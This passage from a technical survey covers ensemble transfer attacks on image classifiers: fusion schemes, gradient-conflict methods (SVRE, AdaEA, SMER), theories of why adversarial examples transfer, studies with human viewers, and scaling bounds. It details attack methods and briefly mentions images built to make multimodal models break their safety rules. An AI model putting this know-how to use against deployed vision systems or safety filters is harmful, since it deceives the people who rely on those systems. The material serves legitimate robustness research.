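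The main contrary result comes from a targeted attack. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, used 20 surrogates against VGG-19 and found that loss fusion did as well as the other two, or better. They mainly used a margin loss instead of cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\left(\max_{j \neq y^*} l(j) - l(y^*),\; -\kappa\right)$$

Under loss fusion, this loss gives each surrogate full weight until the target class leads every other class by $\kappa$ on that surrogate, and zero weight after that. The attack therefore works only on the surrogates that have not reached that lead. Under logit fusion, it stops as soon as the averaged logits have the lead, even if some surrogates do not. The evidence is thin, since the comparison covers one victim and 100 images. The method also queries the victim and adjusts the weights in response, so the comparison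 does not test transfer alone.

*Strength in Numbers* (2018) compared ways of combining losses in white-box attacks on an ensemble of four networks. Raising the average loss was significantly more effective than raising only the largest. This agrees with the formulas, because in an untargeted attack the largest loss belongs to the network that is already doing worst. But capping each network's loss also weakened the attack, even though a cap should let the attacker concentrate on networks still below it.

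Most recent attacks average logits, usually with equal weights. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) does so with pairs of surrogates, and *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Feature Augmentation* (2024) with sets of four. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) introduces ensemble attacks with the loss-fusion formula but adopts logit fusion, citing its simplicity and effectiveness. In *BlackboxBench* (2023), the strongest of 98 pairings of untargeted attacks reached 78.5%. It combined logit fusion with SIA, which applies several transformations to one image.

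Researchers also use logit fusion for targeted attacks, though the case for it is weaker there. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Local Mixup* (2024) averaged the logits of four models and reached a mean targeted success rate of about 57% on the held-out fifth model. This shows that logit fusion can work well in targeted attacks, but not that it works better than loss fusion.

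### Surrogates without a shared list of classes

Averaging logits or probabilities requires every surrogate to have the same classes in the same order. If one model has 1,000 ImageNet classes and another has 80 kinds of everyday object, their outputs don't line up and can't be averaged class by class. Loss fusion requires only a loss value from each surrogate, so the attacker can choose a suitable target for each model and add up the losses.

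Cai and colleagues relied on this to attack object detectors, which locate and name the objects in an image. They used each surrogate detector's own training loss and tried to make the victim miss a stop sign. With two equally weighted surrogates, the first image they sent fooled the detector RetinaNet 27% of the time, before any adjustment based on its output.

Some surrogates have no classes at all. An image encoder such as CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and places pictures with similar content close together. To attack several encoders, an attacker can choose a target picture $x^*$ and raise the average cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the altered image:

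$$J = -\sum_k w_k \cos\big(E_k(x),\, E_k(x^*)\big)$$

This is loss fusion with a similarity score in place of the class loss. Averaging the embeddings themselves would not be meaningful, because encoders may produce embeddings of different lengths, and the same position may not represent the same thing in each.

Cosine similarity also avoids the problem of scale, since multiplying an encoder's output by a constant leaves the similarity unchanged. But it gives less extra weight to lagging surrogates than cross-entropy does. For embeddings of equal length, the size of the gradient with respect to the embedding is proportional to $\sqrt{1 - \cos^2}$, so the gradient at a similarity of 0.9 is still 44% as large as at 0.1. With cross-entropy and two classes, the gradient with respect to the logits at a target probability of 0.9 is only 11% as large as at 0.1.

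## When the surrogates' gradients conflict

Fusion gives the attacker one gradient to follow, but the surrogates behind it rarely point the same way. Gradient conflict is the partial cancellation that results. Suppose an image has only two pixel values, and an untargeted attack uses surrogates A and B, whose loss gradients are

$$g_A = (1, 3), \qquad g_B = (1, -3)$$

Raising the first value increases both losses, while raising the second increases A's loss and lowers B's. The average gradient is $(1, 0)$, which keeps only the component the surrogates share, and a small step of size $\alpha$ along its sign raises each loss by about $\alpha$. The same step along the sign of A's gradient alone would have raised A's loss by $4\alpha$ and lowered B's by $2\alpha$.

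The cancellation is useful if the second component reflects a quirk of A, because an unseen victim probably doesn't share it. But it can also do harm. If B's gradient is $(1, -2)$ instead, the average is $(1, 0.5)$. A sign-based attack ignores size, so it takes a full step in the second component even though the average there is small. A's loss rises by $4\alpha$ while B's falls by $\alpha$, because A's gradient is larger in that component. If the two gradients were exactly opposite, the average would be zero and the attack would stall.

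The gradients of the other surrogates may also outweigh the gradient of the one that most resembles the victim. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attributed some of the failures of ordinary ensemble attacks to this in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, where they developed the Common Weakness Attack. They also warned that reducing the variance between gradients does not always improve transfer.

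Surrogates' gradients normally conflict in some way. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, the signs of different surrogates' gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.006, so two surrogates agreed on the direction for only 50.3% of pixel values. The methods SVRE, AdaEA and SMER are designed to handle such conflicts better than equal weighting does.

### SVRE: correcting each surrogate towards the average

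Training a network on one random example at a time takes little computation per step, but each gradient is a noisy estimate of the average gradient over all the data. Stochastic variance reduced gradient, a method from stochastic optimisation, corrects each estimate using a full average computed slightly earlier. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, applied this correction to surrogates instead of training examples.

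At each step, SVRE computes the fused gradient $g^{ens}$ at the current image $x_t$. It then makes a temporary copy of the image and takes $M$ exploratory steps on the copy. For each of these it picks one surrogate $k$ at random and computes

$$\tilde g_m = \nabla J_k(\tilde x_m) - \left(\nabla J_k(x_t) - g^{ens}\right)$$

where $\tilde x_m$ is the copy after $m$ steps. The bracket measures how far surrogate $k$ differed from the ensemble at $x_t$. At the first exploratory step the copy is still identical to $x_t$, so $\tilde g_0$ equals $g^{ens}$ whichever surrogate comes up. After that, the chosen surrogate contributes only the change in its own gradient since $x_t$. The attacker accumulates these corrected gradients with momentum, moves the copy along their sign, and discards the copy after $M$ steps. The accumulated gradient $\tilde G_M$ then updates the real image:

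$$G_{t+1} = \mu\, G_t + \tilde G_M, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(G_{t+1})\right\}$$

Xiong and colleagues tested SVRE on three Inception-family models and a ResNet. They held out each model in turn as the victim and crafted adversarial examples on the other three, with perturbations of up to 16/255. SVRE raised mean success on the held-out model from 62.8% to 79.0% without momentum and from 84.1% to 93.6% with it. When all four models were surrogates and the victims were three adversarially trained models, SVRE raised the momentum attack's success from 44.0% to 54.2%.

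With four surrogates and $M = 16$, each step needs 36 surrogate gradients instead of four, or nine times the computation. To test whether the extra computation alone explained the gain, Xiong and colleagues gave the equal-weight momentum attack more steps, up to 360 gradients in all, and its success on the victims fell. This is a weak control because extra steps tend to make momentum attacks worse anyway. Spending the extra gradients on randomly transformed copies of the image would have been a harder test. Success peaked at about $M = 16$ on the same three adversarially trained victims that the researchers used to report results.

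The analogy with stochastic optimisation is also loose. The original method removes noise from sampling one example instead of using them all. Equal weighting uses every surrogate at every step, so it has no such noise. SVRE introduces the noise by sampling one surrogate at a time in its inner loop, and then reduces it. Its advantage may therefore come mostly from exploring 16 steps ahead before moving the real image.

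### AdaEA: weights from trial steps

Chen and colleagues designed AdaEA for ensembles that mix transformers with convolutional networks, the older type of classifier that includes the ResNet, VGG and Inception families. It first takes a trial step along the sign of each surrogate's own gradient. If $s_{k,i}$ is surrogate $k$'s loss after the trial step computed on surrogate $i$, then each surrogate $i$ of the $K$ in the ensemble gets the score and weight

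$$\rho_i = \frac{\beta}{K-1}\sum_{k \neq i} \frac{s_{k,i}}{s_{k,k}}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\rho_i}}{\sum_j e^{\rho_j}}$$

The ratio compares the loss that $i$'s step causes on $k$ with the loss that $k$'s own step causes. Surrogates whose steps work well on the others get more weight, and the constant $\beta$, set to 10, controls how much more. If one surrogate's ratios average 0.6 and another's average 0.5, the first gets $e^{1}$, or about 2.7, times the weight of the second.

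AdaEA then filters out pixels where the surrogates' gradients conflict. At each pixel, every surrogate's gradient has three values, one per colour. The attacker computes the cosine similarity between each pair of surrogates' gradients, averages over the pairs, and sets the fused gradient to zero wherever the average is $-0.3$ or lower. In the two-pixel example, a filter like this would stop a small remainder from getting a full-sized step.

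The threshold is odd, however. Chen and colleagues chose it in a test with two surrogates, whose similarity can be as low as $-1$. Their main experiments use four surrogates, and the average pairwise similarity of four vectors can't fall below $-1/3$. As they describe the filter, it should therefore act in those experiments only where the four directions cancel almost completely.

Those experiments used two small convolutional networks and two small transformers as surrogates, with four victims of each type. The basic iterated attack ran for 20 steps with a perturbation limit of 8/255. AdaEA raised mean success from 26.6% to 45.1% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes, but much less on ImageNet, from 46.4% to 49.4%. In a separate CIFAR-10 test starting from 27.3%, the weights alone gave 39.8%, the filter alone 42.4%, and both together 44.8%, so the two parts seem to fix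 much the same problem. Chen and colleagues chose the values of $\beta$ and the threshold that maximized average success on the victims, which an attacker without access to the victims could not do.

With four surrogates, each step requires the four individual gradients, 16 forward passes to measure the trial steps, and then the gradient of the reweighted ensemble.

### SMER: one surrogate at a time

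Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability*, took the opposite view of disagreement. They argued that SVRE and AdaEA suppress differences between surrogates that could help the attack, especially when the victim has an unfamiliar design. SMER keeps an inner loop like SVRE's but drops the correction. It goes through the surrogates in random order, using each once before repeating any, and adds each one's gradient to a running total:

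$$\tilde g_{m+1} = \mu\, \tilde g_m + \frac{\nabla_x J(\omega_i\, l_i(\tilde x_m), y)}{\left\|\nabla_x J(\omega_i\, l_i(\tilde x_m), y)\right\|_1}$$

Here $l_i$ is the chosen surrogate's logits and $\omega_i$ its learned weight. The temporary image moves along the sign of $\tilde g_{m+1}$, so the next surrogate starts from the image the last one produced. After 16 inner steps with four surrogates, the accumulated gradient updates the real image, as in SVRE.

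SMER also adjusts the ensemble weights at every inner step. It treats the weighted ensemble's loss, $R = J\left(\sum_i \omega_i\, l_i(\tilde x_m), y\right)$, as a reward and updates the weights by gradient descent on $-\ln R$. Tang and colleagues call this reinforcement learning, although it is ordinary optimisation of a loss the attacker can differentiate.

It is unclear what the weights contribute. The algorithm divides each surrogate's gradient by its $L_1$ norm, so a larger $\omega_i$ does not give surrogate $i$ a larger share of the update. It only makes that surrogate's softmax more confident, which can change the relative contributions of the wrong classes to the gradient but would have no effect with only two classes. Tang and colleagues report that both the reweighting and the one-at-a-time steps help, but they add the steps on top of the reweighting and never test the steps without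 it. In *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, attacking surrogates in turn beat logit fusion without any learned weights.

They report that momentum SMER reached a success rate of 62.1%, against 44.0% for equal weights, with the same four surrogates and three adversarially trained victims as in Xiong and colleagues' test. With AdaEA's mixed surrogates and a perturbation limit of 16/255, it raised success from 81.8% to 90.8% on convolutional victims and from 78.5% to 88.4% on transformers. In a targeted attack that also transformed the input, it raised success on the adversarially trained victims from 2.3% to 27.3%.

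Each outer step takes 16 surrogate gradients instead of four, and each inner step also runs all four surrogates to compute the reward. The equal-weight attack also ran for ten outer steps, so it used far less computation.

Some of the baselines are also doubtful. For the adversarially trained victims, Tang and colleagues' equal-weight and SVRE figures match Xiong and colleagues' to the nearest decimal, even for two attacks that blur the gradient, where Xiong and colleagues specify a 7×7 filter and Tang and colleagues a 5×5 one. Tang and colleagues appear to have reused the earlier figures. If so, part of SMER's lead in those two comparisons may come from the difference in filter size.

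### Does equal weighting waste the ensemble?

All three methods start from the idea that plain averaging doesn't make full use of the individual surrogates. *Harmonizing Intra-coherence and Inter-divergence in Ensemble Attacks for Adversarial Transferability* (2025) likewise attributes the limits of averaging to its fixed weights. However, SVRE picks surrogates with equal probability and never reweights them, and SMER visits each one equally often. Their gains may show that averaging all the gradients at one point is a poor way to search, but they provide little evidence about whether the weights should be equal, which AdaEA tests more directly.

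Each method also beats equal weighting in the paper that introduced it, but can do worse than equal weighting in papers that propose competing methods. Chen and colleagues found that SVRE with momentum lowered the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 37.1% to 23.0%. Tang and colleagues found that AdaEA with momentum lowered it on adversarially trained victims from 44.0% to 37.0%. Differences this large probably come more from settings and implementation than from gradient conflict.

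Two later papers compared all three methods, though each also proposed its own. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* attacked four convolutional surrogates at 16/255 and measured success on eight victims, half of them defended. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, used AdaEA's mixed surrogates at 8/255 against nine transformers and eight convolutional networks. The figures below are all for momentum attacks.

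| Attack | Four convolutional surrogates: success (%) | Minutes per 1,000 images | Mixed surrogates: success on transformers (%) | Mixed surrogates: success on convolutional networks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 72.6 | about 6 | 39.3 | 46.3 |
| SVRE | 79.8 | 36.8 | 37.1 | 51.5 |
| AdaEA | 73.8 | 88.7 | 44.3 | 50.9 |
| SMER | 80.4 | 92.9 | 48.4 | 54.3 |

(For AdaEA on convolutional networks, Zou and colleagues print an average of 47.6%, but their eight individual rates average 50.9%.)

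AdaEA gained only 1.2 points when all the surrogates were convolutional, and about five when they were mixed. Without momentum, its gains with mixed surrogates were 10 to 14 points. Unequal weights and filtering therefore seem to help when the surrogates differ greatly in design and the attack has nothing else, such as momentum, to steady its direction. According to Zou and colleagues, AdaEA steadies the direction but reduces diversity, while SMER keeps the diversity but may follow a less accurate direction.

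SMER has the most consistent lead in these two comparisons, but some of that lead may come from using more random versions of the image. When Zou and colleagues added random resizing and padding, SMER's lead over equal weights on transformers grew from 9 points to 22. An attack with 16 inner steps can draw 16 random versions for each real update, whereas the equal-weight attack normally draws one. Using more versions also helped equal-weight logit fusion in *Bag of Tricks*.

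Nor do the gains appear everywhere: in Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, all three methods finished within two points of equal weighting.

An attacker with more models available has a faster option. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* kept equal weights but drew four models at random from a pool of 20 at each step. This reached 88.4% in 5.9 minutes, eight points more than SMER in about a sixteenth of the time. The comparison favours the random draw, because the other methods used only four models throughout. It still suggests that the choice of surrogates matters more than their weights, and that reweighting improves on equal weights by less than the original papers imply.

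## Why different models share the same weaknesses

It is surprising that adversarial examples transfer at all, given how much surrogates' gradients conflict. Liu and colleagues found average cosine similarities of only 0.01 to 0.04 between the gradients of their five ImageNet models, so any two models' gradients were almost at right angles. Even pairs of ResNets reached only 0.03 or 0.04. Yet the models' decision boundaries lay close together when the researchers mapped how each model classified altered versions of a photograph.

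### Orthogonal gradients and neighbouring boundaries

Liu and colleagues altered a photograph of an anemone fish along two perpendicular directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random direction, and recorded how five models classified every point in the resulting plane. Each model was correct within a region around the original photograph, and the five regions had nearly the same outline. The regions were narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction, so following a gradient computed on one model also reduced the change needed to make the others misclassify the image.

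They drew another map for a targeted example made using every model except ResNet-101. The areas where the four surrogates gave the target label overlapped well. ResNet-101 also had such an area, much smaller but with almost the same centre. Targeted attacks may gain so much from an ensemble because the victim's target region is small and the middle of the surrogates' shared region is a good place to look for it. Both maps are flat slices through a space of about 150,000 dimensions, taken around a single photograph, so they illustrate the pattern but don't show how common it is.

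*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured decision boundaries more systematically, comparing logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network on handwritten digits and malware. For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the input to either one, even in random directions. Between two neural networks trained on digits, the gap in the adversarial direction averaged 0.32, while the nearest boundary was 1.64 away, so a perturbation of length 5 goes well past both boundaries.

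Models can share weaknesses even when their gradients are nearly orthogonal, because a perturbation only has to be partly aligned with a model's gradient to raise its loss. Tramèr and colleagues prove that if a cosine of $\alpha$ with the gradient is enough, up to $1/\alpha^2$ mutually orthogonal directions will work, which is 25 when $\alpha = 0.2$. In one pair of digit-classification networks, they found about 44 orthogonal directions per image that fooled the first network, and about 25 of these also fooled the second. Convolutional networks shared far fewer, about two out of 15.

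A gradient also describes the loss only at one point, where it can be very noisy. Suppose each model's gradient is the sum of a shared part $s$ and a private part $n_k$, with the private parts at right angles to $s$ and to each other. If every private part is seven times as long as $s$, the cosine between two models' gradients is

$$\frac{\|s\|^2}{\|s\|^2 + \|n\|^2} = \frac{1}{1 + 49} = 0.02$$

which is about what Liu and colleagues measured. For comparison, the cosine between two random directions in 150,528 dimensions is typically within 0.003 of zero. The measured similarities are small, but probably not just chance.

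If the part of the gradient specific to each model changes quickly from point to point and the shared part does not, averaging the gradient over nearby points should make the models' gradients more similar. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that this averaging made a surrogate's gradient more similar to the victim's. Averaging over several surrogates should have a similar effect, since their model-specific parts differ. Accordingly, formal bounds on transfer, such as those in *TRS* (2021), depend on both the smoothness of the models and the similarity of their gradients.

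Nearly orthogonal gradients also explain why an adversarial example needs a larger perturbation to transfer than to fool the surrogate. When the cosine between two models' gradients is 0.02, a small step along one model's gradient raises the other's loss only a fiftieth as fast as an equal step along the other's own gradient. When Liu and colleagues kept the distortion to an RMSD of 1.2 to 1.6, their untargeted examples fooled the surrogate every time, but the other models still classified 84% to 100% of them correctly. Most of the examples transferred once the RMSD was around 23.

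### Fragile patterns in the data

Geometry shows that independently trained models have boundaries close together, but not why. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) give the most influential explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that images contain patterns that really do predict the class but can be reversed by a small perturbation. Models trained on similar data learn similar patterns, so a perturbation that reverses them for one model also reverses them for others.

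In their definition, a feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and features scaled to have a mean of zero, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] > 0$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation the budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x + \delta)\right] > 0$$

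A non-robust feature helps a classifier predict the correct label, but a small adversarial change to the input can make it misleading. An animal's ears are probably a robust feature, while a faint texture that tends to accompany one species may not be. Standard training optimizes only for accuracy, so a classifier uses both kinds.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations contain such features by training new models on images that looked wrongly labelled. They chose another class for each CIFAR-10 training image, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary classifier gave that class, and saved it under the new label. For example, a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained each new model on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

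When trained on the perturbed images with random new labels, the new model classified 63.3% of the test images correctly, against 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. It could not have learned this if the perturbations were meaningless noise that happened to upset one network. In a harder version, each class always received the same wrong label, so every dog was labeled a cat. A model that learned from the visible content would then call real dogs cats and do worse than guessing, but the new model still got 43.7% right.

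The harder version, with fixed wrong labels, is better evidence than the version with random labels. With random labels, the perturbation may also push robust features slightly towards the new class, and a later analysis by Gabriel Goh found that this leak could account for a small amount of accuracy. With fixed wrong labels, a model that relied on the robust features would be led to the wrong class.

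Ilyas and colleagues connected this to transfer by training five architectures on the wrongly labelled images, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from those images were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. Five architectures is a small sample, and the result doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of the design, since networks built more like ResNet-50 might both learn its patterns better and be fooled more easily by its adversarial examples.

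Shared fragile patterns do not explain every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not transfer, and a model trained on them does not learn to classify real images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist. If an ensemble attack works mainly through the fragile patterns its surrogates share, using an ensemble should help most when the victim was trained on data similar to theirs.

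### Rival explanations

One alternative explanation is that models share weaknesses because they share a design. An ensemble of ResNets should then work well on another ResNet and poorly on anything else. Liu and colleagues' targeted results fit this to some extent, since ResNet victims were the easiest to fool, but their untargeted single-surrogate results do not. ResNet-50 correctly classified 17% of the examples crafted on VGG-16, and 18% and 21% of those crafted on the other two ResNets. With 100 images those figures are effectively equal, but a similar design should have given the ResNets a clear advantage. The transfer that Papernot and colleagues found between neural networks and decision trees is even harder to explain by architecture.

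Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples transfer because models behave almost linearly. If so, different models' gradients should point in similar directions, one large step should transfer well, and an ensemble should add little beyond averaging out noise. On ImageNet, different models' gradients are nearly orthogonal and one-step targeted attacks fail, which is evidence against the simple version of this account. But Tramèr and colleagues found most of their orthogonal attack directions by treating the loss as linear, which suggests that the linear approximation holds over a useful distance, at least on small problems.

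Adversarial examples do not always transfer between models. On a modified set of digits, they did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, even though both were accurate and vulnerable to direct attack. Two models can apparently solve the same task using different fragile patterns. In that case, adding more surrogates that rely on different patterns from the target model would not help.

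*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes that adversarial examples arise from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. If 100 unrelated features each overlap with "cat" by 0.05, and an attacker activates each of them by 0.1, the "cat" feature rises by 0.5, although each feature contributes only 0.005.

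In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition made models more vulnerable, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. In a ResNet-18, they could test only whether adversarial training reduced superposition, and only indirectly. They also interpret the experiment with wrong labels differently, suggesting that a new model can learn from the perturbations because they combine useful features that interfere with each other.

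This account explains transfer only if different networks also pack their features together in similar ways. An ensemble attack would then exploit the overlaps the surrogates share. The non-robust-features account predicts nearly the same thing, so the success of ensembles doesn't help to choose between the two. Neither does the statistical argument that more surrogates are a better sample of possible victims. Gorton and Lewis themselves note that no explanation is widely accepted.

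### Attacks on inputs and on internal representations

On any of these accounts, models need to respond similarly to images, but they don't need to compute their responses in the same way. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer et al., 2025) uses this distinction to explain why some attacks don't transfer. It compares attacks on the input, which every model receives in the same form, with attacks that alter a model's internal representation of the input.

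The argument compares two networks that give identical outputs for every input but encode information internally along different directions. Any change to the input changes both networks' outputs in the same way. A change to one network's internal values has a different effect when copied into the other, because the same values encode different information there. If the two encodings differ by a random rotation, the copied change is as likely to help the second network as to harm it, and the expected size of the effect shrinks as the number of internal dimensions grows.

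Real networks differ by more than a rotation, so Gupta and colleagues also tested ten ResNet-18 classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Image perturbations worked nearly as well on the other models as on the surrogates. Perturbations of internal layers fooled the attacked models but rarely the others, with some exceptions at the earliest layer tested. Attacking up to seven models together did not seem to help them transfer, so an ensemble does not help when the surrogates share no common coordinates.

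Attacks on a model's internal representations can transfer to another model whose representations are aligned with the first's, for example when both are language models fine-tuned from the same base model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that images act like internal perturbations in some multimodal models, which would explain why earlier researchers failed to transfer images designed to make such models break their safety rules. This explanation can't apply to all image attacks on multimodal models, because some targeted ones transfer well to commercial systems.

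### People as victims

Human viewers are a hard test of the idea that the weakness lies partly in the images, because people share neither the surrogates' design nor their training data. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) attacked ten Inception and ResNet networks together. They gave each network a first layer that blurs the image towards its edges, as the eye does, and used a perturbation limit of 32/255, twice the usual one. The perturbations were visible, but they did not change what people thought the images showed when viewers had time to look.

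The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of noise patterns, and then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. As a control, the researchers flipped the perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture, which kept its size and texture but meant it no longer matched the image. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two unseen networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the unflipped ones succeeded against those networks 57% to 89% of the time.

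People also made more mistakes on the adversarial pictures than on the controls. This was true of 22 of the 35 participants in the cat and dog sessions. In another test, neither answer was correct. For example, participants might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They chose the attacker's class significantly more than half the time, which damage to the picture alone would not explain.

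*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that errors increased by 4 to 9 percentage points over the control (95% confidence interval), with a standardised effect size of 0.66. These figures probably come from the original data rather than a replication, because the number of participants matches in total and in every group, and the two research teams share members.

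Three later experiments each had about 390 participants, no time limit and perturbation budgets of only 2 to 16 levels out of 255. In one, participants saw two copies of the same picture, perturbed towards different classes, and had to say which looked more like, for example, a cat. Even at a budget of 2, they agreed with the networks 52% of the time, slightly more often than chance. A network that the attack had not used agreed 85.3% of the time. People therefore seem to respond to some of the same patterns as networks, but very weakly. Perturbations from both convolutional networks and transformers influenced participants, which is further evidence against a shared design as the cause of the shared weaknesses.

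The choice of surrogate can make the effect much larger. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found that perturbations from a standard ResNet-50 barely affected people, while those from an adversarially trained one changed about 90% of their answers at the largest budget in the main tests. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' account, because adversarial training discourages a network from using fragile patterns and leaves it with ones that people also use. But when so many people see something else, it is debatable whether the image still shows its original content. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) raises the same problem for CIFAR-10, where common attacks often fool people too.

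Other researchers doubt that people and networks share much. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) argues that adversarial examples are very unlikely to exist for people in the strict sense used for machines. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people can anticipate the labels machines give to such images, but *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement fell to near chance after controlling for the choice of images and answers. The last two studies mostly concern conspicuous or artificial images, so they are only indirect evidence about small perturbations.

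The evidence that people were fooled because the attack used an ensemble is much weaker. Elsayed and colleagues perturbed one picture of a cat towards "dog" using between one and ten networks, and the cat looked more like a dog when they used more networks. But they had picked a cat that already looked rather like a dog, and they did not test this effect on participants.

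## How success grows with the number of surrogates

Most of the attacks described so far used between three and ten surrogates. Researchers have studied larger ensembles by deriving bounds on transfer and by attacking as many as 64 models at once.

### The sampling argument

The argument for using more surrogates builds on Dong and colleagues' comparison of surrogates to training data and the victim model to a new test case. If a perturbation fools 30% of the models an attacker might face, the chance that it fools every randomly drawn surrogate is 30% for one surrogate, 0.8% for four, and 0.0006% for ten. So a perturbation that fools ten surrogates probably fools most other models as well.

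However, the attacker searches a vast number of perturbations rather than testing one chosen in advance, and may find one that fits all ten surrogates by exploiting their individual quirks. Each additional surrogate makes such a perturbation harder to find, so adding surrogates should reduce overfitting.

The argument has four premises. First, a perturbation that works on most models must exist within the budget, since adding surrogates can only help the attacker find one. Second, the surrogates and the victim must come from the same population of models. Third, the surrogates must be reasonably independent draws, because a near-copy of a model already in the ensemble adds almost no information. Fourth, the attacker's optimiser must be able to find a perturbation that does well on all the surrogates, which may get harder as their number grows.

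### A bound on the transferability error

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, turned this argument into an inequality for untargeted attacks. Let $L_P(x)$ be the average loss over the whole population of models and $L_E(x)$ the average over the attacker's $T$ surrogates. (In this section $T$ counts surrogates, not attack steps.) The best possible image within the budget, $x^*$, maximises $L_P$, but the attacker can only look for $\hat x$, which maximises $L_E$. The transferability error is the loss the attacker misses out on:

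$$\mathrm{TE} = L_P(x^*) - L_P(\hat x)$$

Adding and subtracting $L_E$ at both images gives

$$\mathrm{TE} = \left[L_P(x^*) - L_E(x^*)\right] + \left[L_E(x^*) - L_E(\hat x)\right] + \left[L_E(\hat x) - L_P(\hat x)\right]$$

The middle bracket is never positive, because $\hat x$ maximises $L_E$. Each of the other two brackets is at most the largest gap between $L_P$ and $L_E$ at any image, so the error is at most twice that gap. For example, if the surrogates' average is always within 0.3 of the population's, the error is at most 0.6.

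It remains to bound the gap. Yao and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\mathrm{TE} \le 4 R_T + \sqrt{\frac{18\,\gamma \beta^2}{T} \ln \frac{2^{2 + 1/\gamma}\, H_a^{1/a}}{\delta}}$$

Here $\beta$ is the largest value the loss can take, $a$ is any number above 1, and $\gamma = a/(a-1)$. $R_T$ is a version of Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how easily a learner can fit noise:

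$$R_T = \mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\sup_x \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \sigma_i\, J_i(x, y)\right]$$

Each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and $J_i$ is the loss on surrogate $i$. The signs split the surrogates into two groups. If, for nearly every split, some image has a high loss on one group and a low loss on the other, $R_T$ is large and the attacker can easily overfit. For fully connected networks, Yao and colleagues show that $R_T$ is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt T$. The constant grows with the networks' depth and the size of their weights.

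The Hellinger integral $H_a$ measures how far the surrogates are from being independent draws. It equals 1 when they are independent and grows with their dependence. Standard learning theory assumes independent samples, but Yao and colleagues did not want to assume this of models trained for similar tasks. Their bound still does not apply under extreme dependence, such as when one surrogate is always an exact copy of another.

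If the dependence among surrogates is fixed, both terms shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, so an attacker needs four times as many surrogates to halve the bound. But at realistic ensemble sizes, the bound is too loose to guarantee anything. In the most favourable case, with independent surrogates and $\gamma$ close to 1, the second term at 95% confidence is about $9.6\beta/\sqrt T$. For 64 surrogates this is $1.2\beta$, although the error can never exceed $\beta$. Even ignoring the first term, the attacker needs 92 surrogates before the bound falls below $\beta$.

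Yao and colleagues also attacked a ResNet-18 using up to 18 small networks, on digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. Success rose with the number of surrogates on all three datasets. But they added the fully connected networks first, then the convolutional ones. The ResNet-18 is convolutional too, so some of the improvement may come from better surrogates rather than more of them.

### An asymptotic rate

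Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, derived a rate instead of a bound. (They are not the group that ran the 2016 test on five models.) They consider targeted attacks, so the attacker now minimises the loss. The excess loss is the population loss at the attacker's image minus the lowest population loss possible. For cross-entropy, they find that $2T$ times the excess loss approaches a chi-squared distribution with $D$ degrees of freedom, where $D$ is the number of input dimensions. The mean of that distribution is $D$, so

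$$L_P(\hat x) - L_P(x^*) \approx \frac{D}{2T}$$

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has $D = 150{,}528$ pixel values. With 64 surrogates, the formula gives an excess loss of 1,176, while a classifier that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 classes has a loss of only 6.9. The attacker would need about 75,000 surrogates to bring the excess down to 1. The formula describes what happens when the surrogates greatly outnumber the pixel values, so it can't be used to predict whether an attack with 64 surrogates will succeed. No one has tested an attack anywhere near the size it describes.

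The derivation also assumes that the gradient of the loss is zero at the best image. This is often false when the perturbation is limited to 8/255, because the best image may lie at that limit, where the loss would keep falling if the attacker could go further.

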